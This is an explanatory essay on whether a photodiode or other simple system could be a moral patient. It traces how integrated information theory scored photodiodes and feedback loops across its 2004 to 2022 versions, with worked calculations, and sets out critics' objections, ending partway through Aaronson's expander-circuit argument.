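# Can a simple organism or machine be a moral patient? Thresholds of sentience and the case of the photodiode

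## Moral patients, sentience and the photodiode

A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Most people would count humans and dogs as moral patients, but not cups and cars. Moral philosophers and consciousness scientists have not settled how little structure a moral patient can have. Candidates near the lower limit include insects, worms, single cells and small computer programs. The simplest is the photodiode, an electronic component that responds to light. It entered the debate through the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), which for some years implied that a photodiode has a minimal experience of its own. If that is right, and if experience is enough to make something a moral patient, then people have a moral reason to care how they treat a photodiode.

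### Patients, agents and moral weight

Philosophers also describe moral patients as having moral status, moral standing or moral considerability. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, collected these terms for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and noted that writers sometimes use them interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that a thing with moral status must count morally, if only a little, and must count for its own sake. A car fails the second condition, because someone who smashes a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour, not the car. Kant took a similar view of animals. He thought cruelty to them is bad because it makes people more likely to mistreat other humans, which means that people have duties concerning dogs but owe the dogs nothing.

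Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, take moral status to mean that a being's welfare counts toward that total. Their opponents take it to mean that there are reasons to act for the being's sake even when doing so would not maximize total welfare, and that ignoring those reasons wrongs the being itself. On both views, things must be able to go well or badly for the being. The philosopher DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, explains this in terms of interests. On his analysis, a thing has moral status when it has interests, when moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and when those obligations depend on its interests. A cat clearly meets these conditions. A car needs oil to run and the moon must avoid destruction to go on existing, but DeGrazia denies that either has interests, because neither experiences what happens to it. He says the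 same of plants and bacteria. Some environmental philosophers disagree and hold that being alive is enough for some moral status. A photodiode is not alive, so if it is a moral patient at all, the most likely reason is that it has experiences.

A moral agent, as distinct from a moral patient, is a being that is accountable for at least some of its conduct and so is open to praise and blame. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, points out that for followers of Kant the agents and the patients are the same beings, namely persons, while for utilitarians many animals are patients without being agents. Human infants are the familiar example of patients who are not agents. Cholbi (2015) remarks that bacteria definitely aren't moral agents, which is surely true but leaves open whether they are patients. Likewise, the fact that nobody can blame a photodiode for anything doesn't settle whether it is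 a patient.

Moral weight is how much a being's interests count compared with another's. Muehlhauser's report covers which beings count, not how much they count, and there is good reason to separate the two questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a human and a rabbit that are both about to die. The reason to save the human may be far stronger simply because the human has more to lose, even if the two have the same moral status. Someone could also hold that a photodiode is a moral patient whose interests weigh almost nothing.

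### Experience, valence and sentience

A thing has phenomenal consciousness, or experience, if there is something it is like to be that thing, from its own point of view. DeGrazia doubts that anyone can analyse the idea further. We can only point to experience as what is present when we are awake or dreaming and absent in dreamless sleep or under general anaesthesia. It doesn't require language, memory or a sense of self, and a being that experienced only a faint, unchanging glow would have it.

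Valence is the felt goodness or badness of an experience. Pain has negative valence and pleasure has positive valence. Many experiences seem to have little or no valence. For most people, looking at a grey wall is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers argues that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts are neutral in this way, and adds that standard scientific models of affect allow for neutral states.

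"Sentience" causes confusion because writers use it in different senses. As Chalmers notes, some use it for consciousness in general, others only for consciousness with valence, and a few for mere responsiveness to stimuli, felt or unfelt. A photodiode would be sentient by definition in that last sense, but nothing would follow about its moral status. In *Could a robot feel pain?*, the computer scientist Sharkey (2024) treats sentience and consciousness as the same thing. DeGrazia reserves the word for the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, including satisfaction, frustration and any form of caring. His usage is the most convenient for discussing the photodiode, because it allows us to say that a thing has experience but is not sentient.

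Sentientism is the view that a being is a moral patient if and only if it is sentient. The animal rights activist Richard Ryder, who introduced the term, tied it to both consciousness and pain and pleasure without separating the two. Chalmers therefore splits the view into "consciousness sentientism", on which any capacity for experience is enough to make a being a moral patient, and "affective sentientism", which requires a capacity for experience with valence. He traces the affective version from Jeremy Bentham, who asked whether animals can suffer, to Peter Singer. If "sentience" is used in DeGrazia's sense, sentientism is the affective version.

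### Why reacting to harm is not yet pain

A person who touches a hot stove usually pulls the hand away before feeling any pain, and the brain has no part in starting the movement. Indiana University's *Reflexes*, a chapter of a physiology textbook, describes the signal's route. Receptors in the skin activate a sensory neuron that runs to the spinal cord. There the signal crosses two synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) and reaches a motor neuron, which makes the biceps contract. Meanwhile, another cell in the cord inhibits the neurons driving the triceps, which had been extending the arm towards the stove.

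The spinal cord here carries out nociception, which is the detection of damaging stimuli and the reactions this triggers, whether or not anything is felt. Pain is an unpleasant experience. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* sets out the definitions of the International Association for the Study of Pain, which treats the two as different phenomena and warns that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone.

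Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia, the patient's heart rate and blood pressure can rise, which is nociception without pain. After a stroke, some people have pain without nociception, and the review *Pain Perception and Modulation* gives phantom limb pain as another case. Spinal cord injury provides a clearer example of nociception without pain. The veterinary paper *Neurological examination of Pacific harbor seal (Phoca vitulina richardii) pups* states that in land mammals, a pinched foot still withdraws after a complete break in the cord above the nerves of the limb, although the animal shows no conscious response because the signal cannot reach its brain.

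Engineers have built the same pattern into machines. Sharkey describes a robot arm by Kuehn and Haddadin that turns collisions into spiking signals, graded by strength, and backs away from the object when the signal is strongest. Few would say that the arm feels pain, so withdrawal alone is weak evidence of feeling. Even a light sensor connected to a motor could produce a simple form of it.

### What a photodiode is

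A photodiode has two semiconductor regions that meet at a junction. One region (n-type) has a surplus of mobile electrons, and the other (p-type) has a surplus of "holes", gaps that behave like mobile positive charges. The thin zone around the junction has hardly any free charges and a built-in electric field. A photon with enough energy frees an electron there and leaves a hole behind. According to IEEE, the engineers' professional body, the field then sweeps the electron to one side and the hole to the other, and a current flows in the external circuit. In the dark, heat still produces a small current.

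According to the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the current through a photodiode with a voltage across it is proportional to the light it receives. A real photodiode therefore has a graded output, with no internal boundary between light and dark. The two-state photodiode in the philosophical literature is an idealisation, roughly a photodiode plus a threshold.

The photodiode appears in a thought experiment by Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*. A person sits before a blank screen and says "light" when it turns on and "dark" when it turns off. A photodiode facing the same screen beeps when the screen is on and stays silent when it is off. Both distinguish light from dark, but presumably only the person consciously sees anything. Tononi asks what explains this difference.

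Later discussions divide the device into two parts: a sensor that light switches on, and a detector that switches on when the sensor does. It needs two parts because IIT uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how much a system specifies as a whole beyond what its parts specify separately. The pair registers only light or dark, not colour or shape. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, a 2014 revision of the theory, describes a different "minimally conscious" photodiode, with a connection running back to the detector.

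The photodiode is a good test case for several reasons. It detects light and can drive a response, so it has the basic structure of the stove reflex and almost nothing else. Almost nobody thinks it can be wronged, and *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, notes the common assumption that a single photodiode has no consciousness at all. Its workings are also fully known. More anatomy might help someone who is unsure about a worm, but two people who know all the physics of a photodiode and still disagree about its experience must be disagreeing about what consciousness is.

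Sympathy is also less likely to distort judgments about a photodiode, which has no face and doesn't squirm. By contrast, Sharkey recounts a workshop whose participants refused to "torture and kill" toy robot dinosaurs, even though they agreed that the toys felt nothing. But people's lack of sympathy for a photodiode doesn't prove that it is insentient, and intuitions about something so alien could be wrong.

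### The argument and its two premises

The case for taking the photodiode seriously fits in three lines:

1. A photodiode has some experience.
2. Whatever has experience is a moral patient.
3. So a photodiode is a moral patient.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who finds it absurd has to give up at least one of them.

Support for premise 1 comes mainly from IIT. IEEE Spectrum's *A Bit of Theory* states that a simple photodiode that detects the presence or absence of light has a Φ of 1 bit. Tononi's 2004 paper is more guarded about the photodiode, but it holds that any physical system has experience to the extent that it can integrate information. One can reject the premise by rejecting IIT, or by accepting IIT and denying that it applies to the photodiode.

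Two older views of the mind bear on the same premise. Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, regardless of the material that fills those roles. A functionalist will probably say that telling light from dark is far too simple a role to amount to experience, but must then say how complex a role would be enough. Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter and exists in some form nearly everywhere. A panpsychist can accept premise 1, or hold that the matter in the photodiode has experience but the device as a whole does not.

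IIT fits neither view. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch allow that some very simple systems may have a little consciousness, but deny it to heaps of sand and to feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through once and never return. They also hold that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that this is because the theory requires physical integration, not merely functional integration.

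Premise 2 can be challenged even if IIT is right about the photodiode. Chalmers tentatively holds that consciousness is enough for moral status. DeGrazia thinks it is necessary but not sufficient, because a being that finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant cannot care what happens to it. A sentientist can therefore accept that the photodiode has a minimal experience and still deny that it is a moral patient. To persuade the sentientist, a defender of the argument would have to show that this experience feels good or bad, and a bare difference between light and dark gives no obvious reason to think so. The ambiguity of "sentient" can hide this gap. "The photodiode is sentient, and sentient beings are moral patients" seems valid, but "sentient" may mean having any experience in the first half and being able to feel pleasure and pain in the second.

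One could also accept that a photodiode is a moral patient but give it minute moral weight. Tononi's paper uses the example of a digital camera whose sensor chip is a collection of a million photodiodes. According to IEEE Spectrum, such a chip has no integrated information as a whole, but each photodiode in it has 1 bit. Anyone who accepts both premises on these grounds would still have to count a million moral patients in one camera.

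Four other simple systems add features that the photodiode lacks:

- A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and acts to close the gap, so it has something like a goal.
- A small learning program changes its behaviour in response to numbers that its programmer calls reward and punishment.
- The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, is alive, avoids harmful stimuli and can learn.
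- An isolated spinal cord consists of the same kind of tissue as a human nervous system and still withdraws a limb from harm, with no brain attached.

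## How integrated information theory gives a photodiode a minimal experience

Tononi asked why the person in front of the screen sees light while the photodiode presumably does not. His answer starts from how many other things each could have registered. He measures in bits the information gained by ruling out these alternatives. A fair coin toss yields 1 bit because it has two equally likely outcomes, and a throw of a fair die yields log₂ 6, or about 2.59 bits, because it has six. A photodiode that registers only light or dark is like the coin, so it generates 1 bit when the screen turns on and it enters one of its two states.

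A person who sees the screen light up rules out far more possibilities than the photodiode does. Suppose the screen showed, in random order, every frame of every film that anyone has made or could make. Each frame would put the person into a different state. Those states were also available when the screen merely turned on, so the experience of plain light excludes all of them, along with darkness. The alternatives count because the brain could have entered those states, whether or not the person thinks about them.

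### The camera

Having many possible states is not sufficient for consciousness, and Tononi illustrates this with a camera. If each of the million photodiodes on its sensor chip has two states, the chip has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, or a million bits, enough for a separate state for every film frame. Yet Tononi assumes that nobody would believe the camera is conscious.

Tononi explains that the million bits belong to a million separate devices. No photodiode on the chip affects any other, so cutting the chip into individual photodiodes would not change the camera's performance. By contrast, he says, surgery that separates the two hemispheres of a brain produces two subjects of experience, each with a smaller repertoire of states than the original. He also argues from introspection that people cannot experience the colours in a scene apart from the shapes, or the left half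 of the visual field apart from the right, however hard they try.

Under IIT, a high score therefore requires a large repertoire of states and a system that cannot be divided into independent parts. The camera chip does not meet the second requirement because its parts are independent. A lone photodiode has almost no repertoire, but the little information it generates might still be unified, which would give it a score above zero.

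### The 2004 definition of Φ

Tononi's first definition of Φ works by dividing a system into two parts, A and B, and testing how strongly each affects the other:

1. Replace the outputs of A with random noise, so that every possible output is equally likely, and measure in bits how much of the resulting variation in B is due to A.
2. Do the same from B to A, and add the two results.
3. Repeat this for every way of dividing the system in two, and find the division with the weakest link. (The search adjusts for the size of the parts, since a small part can carry only a little information.)
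4. The unadjusted total across that weakest link is Φ.

A set of elements was a complex, and so a subject of experience, if its Φ was above zero and no larger set containing it had a higher Φ. In step 3, the camera chip can be divided into two parts that don't influence each other, so its Φ is zero.

The two-part photodiode can be divided in only one way, between the sensor and the detector. If noise turns the sensor on and off at random, the detector follows it, which gives 1 bit. Noise in the detector does not affect the sensor, which gives 0 bits, so the total is 1 bit.

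### The 2008 calculation

In 2008 Tononi returned to the photodiode in *Consciousness as Integrated Information*, with a revised measure from the version of the theory now called IIT 2.0. The 2004 measure describes what a system is capable of in general, while the 2008 measure describes what a system specifies by being in one particular state, which is the set of states it could have been in a moment earlier.

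The sensor and the detector can each be on or off, so the device has four possible states. If we ignore how it works, each of the four is equally likely to have been the earlier state. If the detector is on now, the sensor must have been on a moment before, which rules out two of the four. The detector's earlier state remains unknown, because nothing in the device depends on it. The sensor's present state doesn't rule out any others, since the light outside determines it.

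| Earlier state | Ignoring the mechanism | Given that the detector is now on | With the connection cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor off, detector off | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Sensor off, detector on | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Sensor on, detector off | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Sensor on, detector on | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

To measure how far the probabilities have moved, the theory uses relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a distribution $p$ compared with a baseline $q$, it is

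$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

States with a probability of zero contribute nothing. The two that remain contribute

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

So the device generates 1 bit of information. To find out whether that bit belongs to the whole device or to its parts taken separately, we replace the connection between the sensor and the detector with noise. The detector could then be on whether or not the sensor had been on, so all four earlier states are equally likely again, as the last column shows, and the parts on their own give no information about the earlier state. The relative entropy between the whole and the separated parts is the same sum as before, so Φ is 1 bit. If the detector is off, the two earlier states with the sensor off remain possible, and Φ is again 1 bit.

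Tononi accepted that, strictly speaking, his theory implies that even a binary photodiode is not completely unconscious and has "exactly 1 bit of consciousness". This is compatible with his 2004 remark that the photodiode presumably does not "see" light, because one bit is far too little to count as seeing. The new claim came from applying the formula literally, not from a discovery about photodiodes, and the 2004 formula gives the two-part device the same score.

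### Why the ordinary photodiode lost its bit

The next version of the theory, IIT 3.0, appeared in 2014 and no longer assigns the photodiode the bit. The 2008 calculation counts what the detector's state implies about its cause. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* adds that an element must also have effects within the system, and scores each element by its information about causes or its information about effects, whichever is smaller. The reasoning is that information counts only if it makes a difference to the system itself. An outside observer can infer from the detector's state what the sensor did, but if the detector sends nothing back, its state makes no difference to the device.

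Under this rule, both parts of an ordinary photodiode score zero. Only light switches the sensor, so the sensor has no cause inside the device. The sensor switches the detector, which affects nothing inside the device. The device as a whole also has a Φ of zero. To calculate Φ, IIT 3.0 cuts connections in one direction at a time and uses the cut that makes the least difference. In the photodiode, cutting from detector to sensor makes no difference, because no connection runs that way.

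The 2014 text illustrates the rule with a company's executive board. An employee who transcribes recordings of the board's meetings is affected by it, but he is not an integral part of it if he cannot give it feedback. The same is true of an employee who prints the agenda and never hears back from the board.

The same argument covers every feed-forward system, however large. The input layer has no causes inside the system and the output layer has no effects there, so neither can belong to a complex. Once they are removed, the same is true of the next layers in, and so on until only a collection of unconscious photodiodes is left. The 2014 text describes a small recurrent network with a Φ of 0.76, and a feed-forward network that produces the same outputs from the same inputs over at least four time steps. The feed-forward network needs many more elements, because it has to pass a record of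 each earlier state down a chain, but its Φ is zero. According to IIT, then, nobody can tell whether a device is conscious from its responses to light alone.

### The photodiode with a loop

The photodiode needs a feedback connection to regain a minimal experience. In the 2014 design, a detector receives two inputs from the light and one from a second element, the predictor. The detector turns on when at least two of its three inputs are on. The predictor turns on if the detector was on a moment before.

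When both light inputs come on, the detector turns on, and the predictor turns on one step later. The detector now needs only one light input to stay on, because the predictor supplies the second input it needs. The predictor thus works as a one-step memory. It makes the device more sensitive after it has detected light, which in effect predicts that more light will follow.

This device has a Φ of 1, which can be calculated by hand. When exactly one light input is on, the detector and the predictor each copy the other's previous state. IIT 3.0 replaces relative entropy with the "earth mover's distance", which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

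If the predictor is on, the detector was certainly on a moment ago, whereas without the mechanism the chance would be one half. Half of the probability has to move across a difference of one element, so the distance between the two distributions is 1/2. The distance for the detector's next state is also 1/2. The predictor's score, written as small φ, is the smaller of these two distances, so it is 1/2. By symmetry, the detector's score is also 1/2.

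A cut in either direction destroys both contributions, since each element loses either its cause or its effect. Each loss is the element's φ, which is 1/2, multiplied by its distance from specifying nothing, which is 1 (1/2 on the cause side plus 1/2 on the effect side). The loss is therefore 1/2 for each element and 1 for the pair.

Under the rules of IIT 3.0, the minimally conscious photodiode has an experience only when exactly one of its two light inputs is on, and has none in steady bright light or steady darkness. This is because the theory treats everything outside the candidate system as a fixed background. With both light inputs fixed on, the detector is on whatever the predictor does, and with both fixed off, the predictor's single input is never enough to turn it on. In either case the predictor has no influence on the detector, so the loop between them is broken and Φ falls to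 zero.

### What the experience would be like

In IIT, the quality of an experience depends entirely on how the elements of a complex constrain one another. In the photodiode, the only constraints are that the detector's state specifies something about the predictor's past and future, and the predictor's state specifies something about the detector's. The light is outside the complex, so the photodiode's experience would not be an experience of light.

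If the light sensor is replaced with a binary thermistor, which responds to temperature, and the two internal elements stay connected as before, the constraints between those elements are unchanged. IIT therefore assigns both devices the identical experience, although one detects light and the other detects temperature. A detector that responds only to blue light would have that experience too. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes it roughly as "it is like this rather than not like this", with nothing to specify what "this" is. To experience light as people do, a system would need internal constraints comparable to those in a human brain, rich enough to distinguish light from colours, sounds, shapes and everything else a person might experience.

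In the 2014 analysis, all four combinations of on and off, with one light input, give exactly the same structure, so the photodiode's experience would stay the same as its parts switched on and off. A person who switches between "light" and "dark", by contrast, has two different experiences.

There is some disagreement about that last point. In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, McQueen, Durham and Müller (2026) use a two-element loop to study whether quantum physics could put a system into a mixture of two conscious states. They need states that differ in experience, so they adopt a reading of IIT 3.0 on which it matters which of the loop's four states the probabilities attach to. On this reading, each state gives a distinct experience. They acknowledge that someone could instead treat these differences as mere labels, as the 2014 analysis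 does. They also find that under the newer IIT 4.0 all four states give the same experience. Even within the theory, then, the case that light and dark feel different to a photodiode is weak.

Activity isn't necessary either. An element that is off still constrains what came before and what comes next, provided it could have been on. The 2014 text gives an example of four elements that form a complex while all of them are off. The loop photodiode would also keep its experience with both elements off, as long as they could still respond. An element fixed permanently off contributes nothing, because it has no alternative state to rule out.

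Finally, the experience depends on what surrounds the device. The 2004 definition allowed complexes to overlap, but since 2014 the theory has ruled this out, and among overlapping candidates only the one with the highest integrated information is conscious. If an engineer built the two-element loop into a larger, more strongly integrated network, the loop would stop having an experience of its own, even though its two elements still worked the same way.

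### A single unit is enough in IIT 4.0

IIT 3.0 excluded single elements by definition, because its test for unity involves dividing a system and one element cannot be divided. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) allows a single unit to be a complex, called a monad, if it acts on itself. One of its example networks, with six units, breaks up into a pair and four monads.

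McQueen and colleagues describe a simple monad: a NOT gate, a component whose output is the opposite of its input, with its output fed back in. If the gate is on now, it was off a moment ago and will be off a moment from now. Without the mechanism, each of those past and future states would have had a probability of one half. The gate therefore constrains its own past and future, and under IIT 4.0 it is conscious. Ordinary feed-forward photodiodes still score zero, as Albantakis and colleagues confirm for all purely feed-forward systems.

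IIT 4.0 also changes what Φ adds up. A separate measure, the system's integrated information, now determines which sets of units are complexes. Φ measures how much experience a complex has, and it is the sum of the complex's "distinctions" and "relations". A distinction is a link that some part of the system makes between a cause and an effect. A relation is an overlap between causes or effects that concern the same units in the same state.

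For the two-unit loop, McQueen and colleagues do the sum in full. Call the units A and B, and let each take the other's state at every step. Suppose that A is on and B is off. Given A's state, B will certainly be on at the next step. With the connection replaced by noise, the probability would be one half. IIT 4.0 scores this as the probability multiplied by the logarithm of the improvement:

$$1 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{1/2} = 1$$

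The same calculation for the cause side also gives 1. A distinction takes the smaller of its cause and effect values, so A's distinction has a value of 1. Its cause and effect both concern B in the on state, so they overlap completely, and this relation adds another 1. Unit B contributes the same amounts, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, whichever of its four states the loop is in. The same method gives the NOT gate a total of 2, from one distinction and one relation.

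McQueen and colleagues suggest building the loop from just two optical cables that cross without touching and feed back into each other, with a photon in each. A photon's polarisation, the direction in which its light wave vibrates, serves as on or off. Whether this arrangement is a two-unit system depends on what we count as the units. If the units are the photons, each one's polarisation depends only on its own earlier polarisation, so they are two separate things and there is no loop. If the units are the two places in the cables, the state at each place depends on the earlier state at the other, and the loop exists.

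IIT requires a single answer because it treats consciousness as an objective property. Without a rule for choosing, whether two crossed cables contain one subject or two would depend on how someone described them. McQueen and colleagues choose the places over the photons by applying a principle of IIT 4.0, which holds that among competing candidates, the one that exists is the one that "exists the most". Albantakis and colleagues state this principle for choosing between overlapping sets of units and between coarser and finer units, so applying it to places and photons extends it.

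Pleasantness and unpleasantness have no special role in these calculations. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that affect, the colouring of experience by mood, is not an essential property of experience, because experiences without it are conceivable and people in some altered states have had them. A positive Φ for a photodiode therefore does not imply that its experience feels good or bad.

### Why the scores cannot be compared

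McQueen and colleagues give the loop a Φ of 1 in their introduction and 2 in a later section, both under IIT 3.0. The 2014 text supports 1. Its photodiode, with one light input on, is the same loop under another description and has a published Φ of 1, which the calculation above confirms. The later section also gives each unit a φ of 1, while the earth mover's distance gives 1/2. This difference would account for the doubling.

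The value of 2 is correct for IIT 2.0. Each unit's present state fixes the other's earlier state, so only one of the pair's four possible earlier states remains. The relative entropy is therefore log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and cutting the connections eliminates both bits.

| Version | One-way photodiode | Two-unit loop | How it measures differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT 2.0 (2008) | 1 bit | 2 bits | Relative entropy |
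| IIT 3.0 (2014) | 0 | 1 | Earth mover's distance |
| IIT 4.0 (2022) | 0 | 4 ibits | Intrinsic difference |

The three numbers measure different things, so they don't show that the loop became half as conscious in 2014 and four times as conscious in 2022. In IIT 2.0, Φ is a reduction in uncertainty about the past. In IIT 3.0, it measures how far probability must be moved, weighted by the scores of the elements. In IIT 4.0, it is a sum over distinctions and relations, and Albantakis and colleagues named its unit the "ibit" to distinguish it from ordinary bits. Even equal values can't be compared across versions. The one-way photodiode of 2008 and the loop photodiode of 2014 both have a Φ of 1, but they are different devices scored by different formulas, and each version ranks the loop above the one-way device.

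Scores can be compared within one version of the theory. The two-unit loop scores 4 ibits on the IIT 4.0 scale, and Albantakis and colleagues give 7.65 to a slightly noisy ring of six units that each copy the one before. A six-unit network with denser, more specialised connections scores 6,747. Relations account for most of the gap, since the specialised network has more than 600,000 of them, compared with two in the two-unit loop.

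Proponents of IIT compare systems at the bottom of the scale with matter near absolute zero, which still has a temperature although nobody would call it warm. A photodiode with minimal Φ would likewise have some experience, although in everyday speech we would call it unconscious. The comparison explains how someone can accept this result without thinking that photodiodes have anything like a mental life. It fits the theory's history less well, because revisions of IIT have changed which systems have no experience, while switching from kelvin to Celsius does not change which bodies are at absolute zero. The 2014 revision added the one-way photodiode to the systems without experience, and IIT 4.0 removed the single unit that acts on itself.

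## Objections to the conscious photodiode and the replies

The IIT case for a conscious photodiode rests on the claims that the device has some integrated information of its own and that integrated information is experience. Critics have attacked both claims.

### Does the information exist without an observer?

In a 2013 review of a book by Koch, the philosopher John Searle argued that information cannot explain consciousness. Some information, he said, is the content of a person's conscious thought. All other information is relative to an observer, because a conscious person attributes it to a system that has none of its own, as people do with computers. On this view, since a photodiode isn't already conscious, its information must exist only for someone who knows what the device does.

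Koch and Tononi replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books, and Searle answered them there. He quoted the passage attributing "exactly 1 bit of consciousness" to the photodiode and said this claim looks like a *reductio ad absurdum*, a consequence absurd enough to refute any theory that implies it.

Koch and Tononi agreed with Searle that information in Claude Shannon's theory of communication depends on an observer and that consciousness does not. They said that integrated information is different from Shannon's because it counts only differences that make a difference to the system itself. Lombardi and López (2018), in *What Does ‘Information’ Mean in Integrated Information Theory?*, interpret this as a causal notion. To find out what information a system has in this sense, an experimenter has to set one element on or off and see what else changes, because recording which states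 tend to occur together is not enough.

This answers much of Searle's objection. If turning the sensor on makes the detector turn on, it does so whether or not anyone is watching or interprets the sensor's state as "light". But Searle was right about the device he was discussing. Under IIT 3.0, published a year after the exchange, the one-way photodiode no longer has its bit, because that bit made no difference to the device itself. Koch and Tononi's reply works for the photodiode with a loop, whose two elements act on each other.

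### No real photodiode has a known Φ

The photodiode with a Φ of 1 is an idealised diagram of units that are either on or off and update at the same time. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* why nobody can yet apply the formula for Φ to a real physical system.

Calculating Φ for a piece of matter requires a "graining", which is a choice of how to divide the matter into components, how long a time step lasts, and what counts as a state of each component. Under IIT, the correct graining is the one that gives the most integrated information, so in principle the choice isn't up to the observer. In practice, nobody has worked out how to search through all the possible grainings, and for many of them the formula gives no answer, because it needs the probability of each next state given only the present state. If we describe a swinging pendulum by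 its position alone, for example, we can't tell where it will go next, because that also depends on whether it is moving left or right. Similarly, under the grainings scientists usually use to model brains, a brain's next state depends on its past states as well as its present one.

The calculation also has a problem with continuous quantities, such as the current in a photodiode. It compares a system with a baseline in which all its states are equally likely, and no such baseline exists for a quantity without fixed limits.

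According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. Nobody knows the Φ of a real photodiode, or even whether it is above zero. They also object to describing measurements of brain activity as approximations to Φ. An approximation has a known limit on its error, as when an engineer uses Newton's theory instead of Einstein's to plot a rocket's path. The brain measurements are proxies, as a country's economic output is for its standard of living.

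System integrated information, the quantity that picks out complexes in IIT 4.0, can be unstable even in toy networks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated it for networks of four noisy units. At one setting it was 1.13 bits, and an arbitrarily small drop in the reliability of one unit reduced it to 0.33 bits. This happens because the formula selects the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection but reports the total loss, so a tiny change can switch which cut it selects. The full cause–effect structure, which in IIT determines what the experience is like, changed by only 0.02%, so the jump reflects the measure more than any change in experience.

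None of this shows that a photodiode lacks experience. A better definition might still give a positive value to very simple loops. Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether anyone can find a definition that works for real matter.

### Why should integrated information feel like anything?

Searle's "deepest objection" was that integrated information theory is unmotivated. Even if we could use physics alone to work out how much integrated information a system has, he argued, that would not explain why there would be something it is like to be that system.

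Michael Cerullo develops this objection in *The Problem with Phi*. He traces the theory to Tononi's idea that a person is more conscious than a photodiode because the person's state rules out more alternatives. Cerullo doesn't share that intuition and finds no argument for it. Brains do distinguish an enormous number of states, but we would expect this of any organ that represents the world, and it doesn't show that ruling out alternatives produces experience. He thinks integrated information might, at most, be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

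Proponents of IIT also cite evidence from the brain. Surgery that separates the hemispheres seems to produce two subjects, and people who lose the cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, remain conscious. To show that this evidence is weak, Cerullo invented a rival called Circular Coordinated Message Theory, in which consciousness is the amount of information travelling around feedback loops. This theory also predicts two subjects after the surgery, because each hemisphere keeps its own loops, and an unconscious cerebellum, because the modules of the cerebellum have few connections with one another. Cerullo considers his theory trivial, and if it explains these facts as well as IIT does, they are not much evidence for IIT.

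According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tononi regards his argument from the features of experience to physical properties as an inference to the best explanation. Experience is unified and specific, and a physical system whose parts constrain one another in a unified and specific way would explain this well. This form of argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how poor the alternatives are. Cerullo's example suggests that alternatives are easy to find.

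IIT has also inspired some successful experiments. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the electrical response across the scalp. The response is varied and widespread in people who are awake, but local and uniform in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Doctors now use an index based on this difference to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues consider the index an achievement. But they distinguish "strong" IIT, which identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities everywhere in nature, from "weak" IIT, which looks for quantities that accompany consciousness in particular settings, and the pulse experiments fit both versions.

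Only strong IIT has implications for a photodiode. When people fall asleep, both their consciousness and their brain's integration decline. It doesn't follow that something without a brain is conscious to whatever small extent it is integrated.

### Circuits with more Φ than a person

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, objected in 2014 that the theory would make some simple systems far more conscious than any human. He said it would be fine if very simple systems turned out to be slightly conscious, so he was not objecting to the conscious photodiode.

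His construction works as follows:

1. Take a list of *n* whole numbers, each between 0 and *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime number larger than *n*. Whenever a sum reaches *p* it wraps round to 0, like the hours on a clock.
2. Treat the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, and replace them with the values of that polynomial at the points 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *n*.
3. Every new number now depends on every old one. However one divides the list into two parts, each part affects the other as strongly as their sizes allow, so the system has no weak link.

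We can check this by hand with two numbers and *p* = 5. The list (3, 4) stands for the polynomial 3 + 4*x*. Its value at 1 is 7, which wraps round to 2, and its value at 2 is 11, which wraps round to 1, so the new list is (2, 1). If we replace the first number with noise, the second result takes each of its five possible values equally often, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Replacing the second number with noise has the same effect on the first result. By the 2004 method, this calculation has a Φ of about 4.64 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two-part photodiode.

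For longer lists, every division is equally weak, and the definition doesn't say how to break the tie. Aaronson gets round this by using only half the points and using each of them twice, which makes one division the weakest. The result is

$$\Phi = \frac{n}{2}\log_2 p$$

which grows without limit as the list gets longer. He adds that the change reduces the real integration in the system, and that a measure which needs such a trick is not very robust. With *n* around 10¹⁴, which he thinks existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates polynomials, as the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs do.

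One might object that real circuits cannot connect every part to every other part. Aaronson answers that they don't have to, because information also spreads widely in an "expander" network, where each logic gate may have only three wires but any group of gates connects to a larger group of others. One might also object that the computation runs in only one direction, which would give it a Φ of zero under versions of integrated information theory since 2014. Aaronson answers this by feeding each output back in as the next input.

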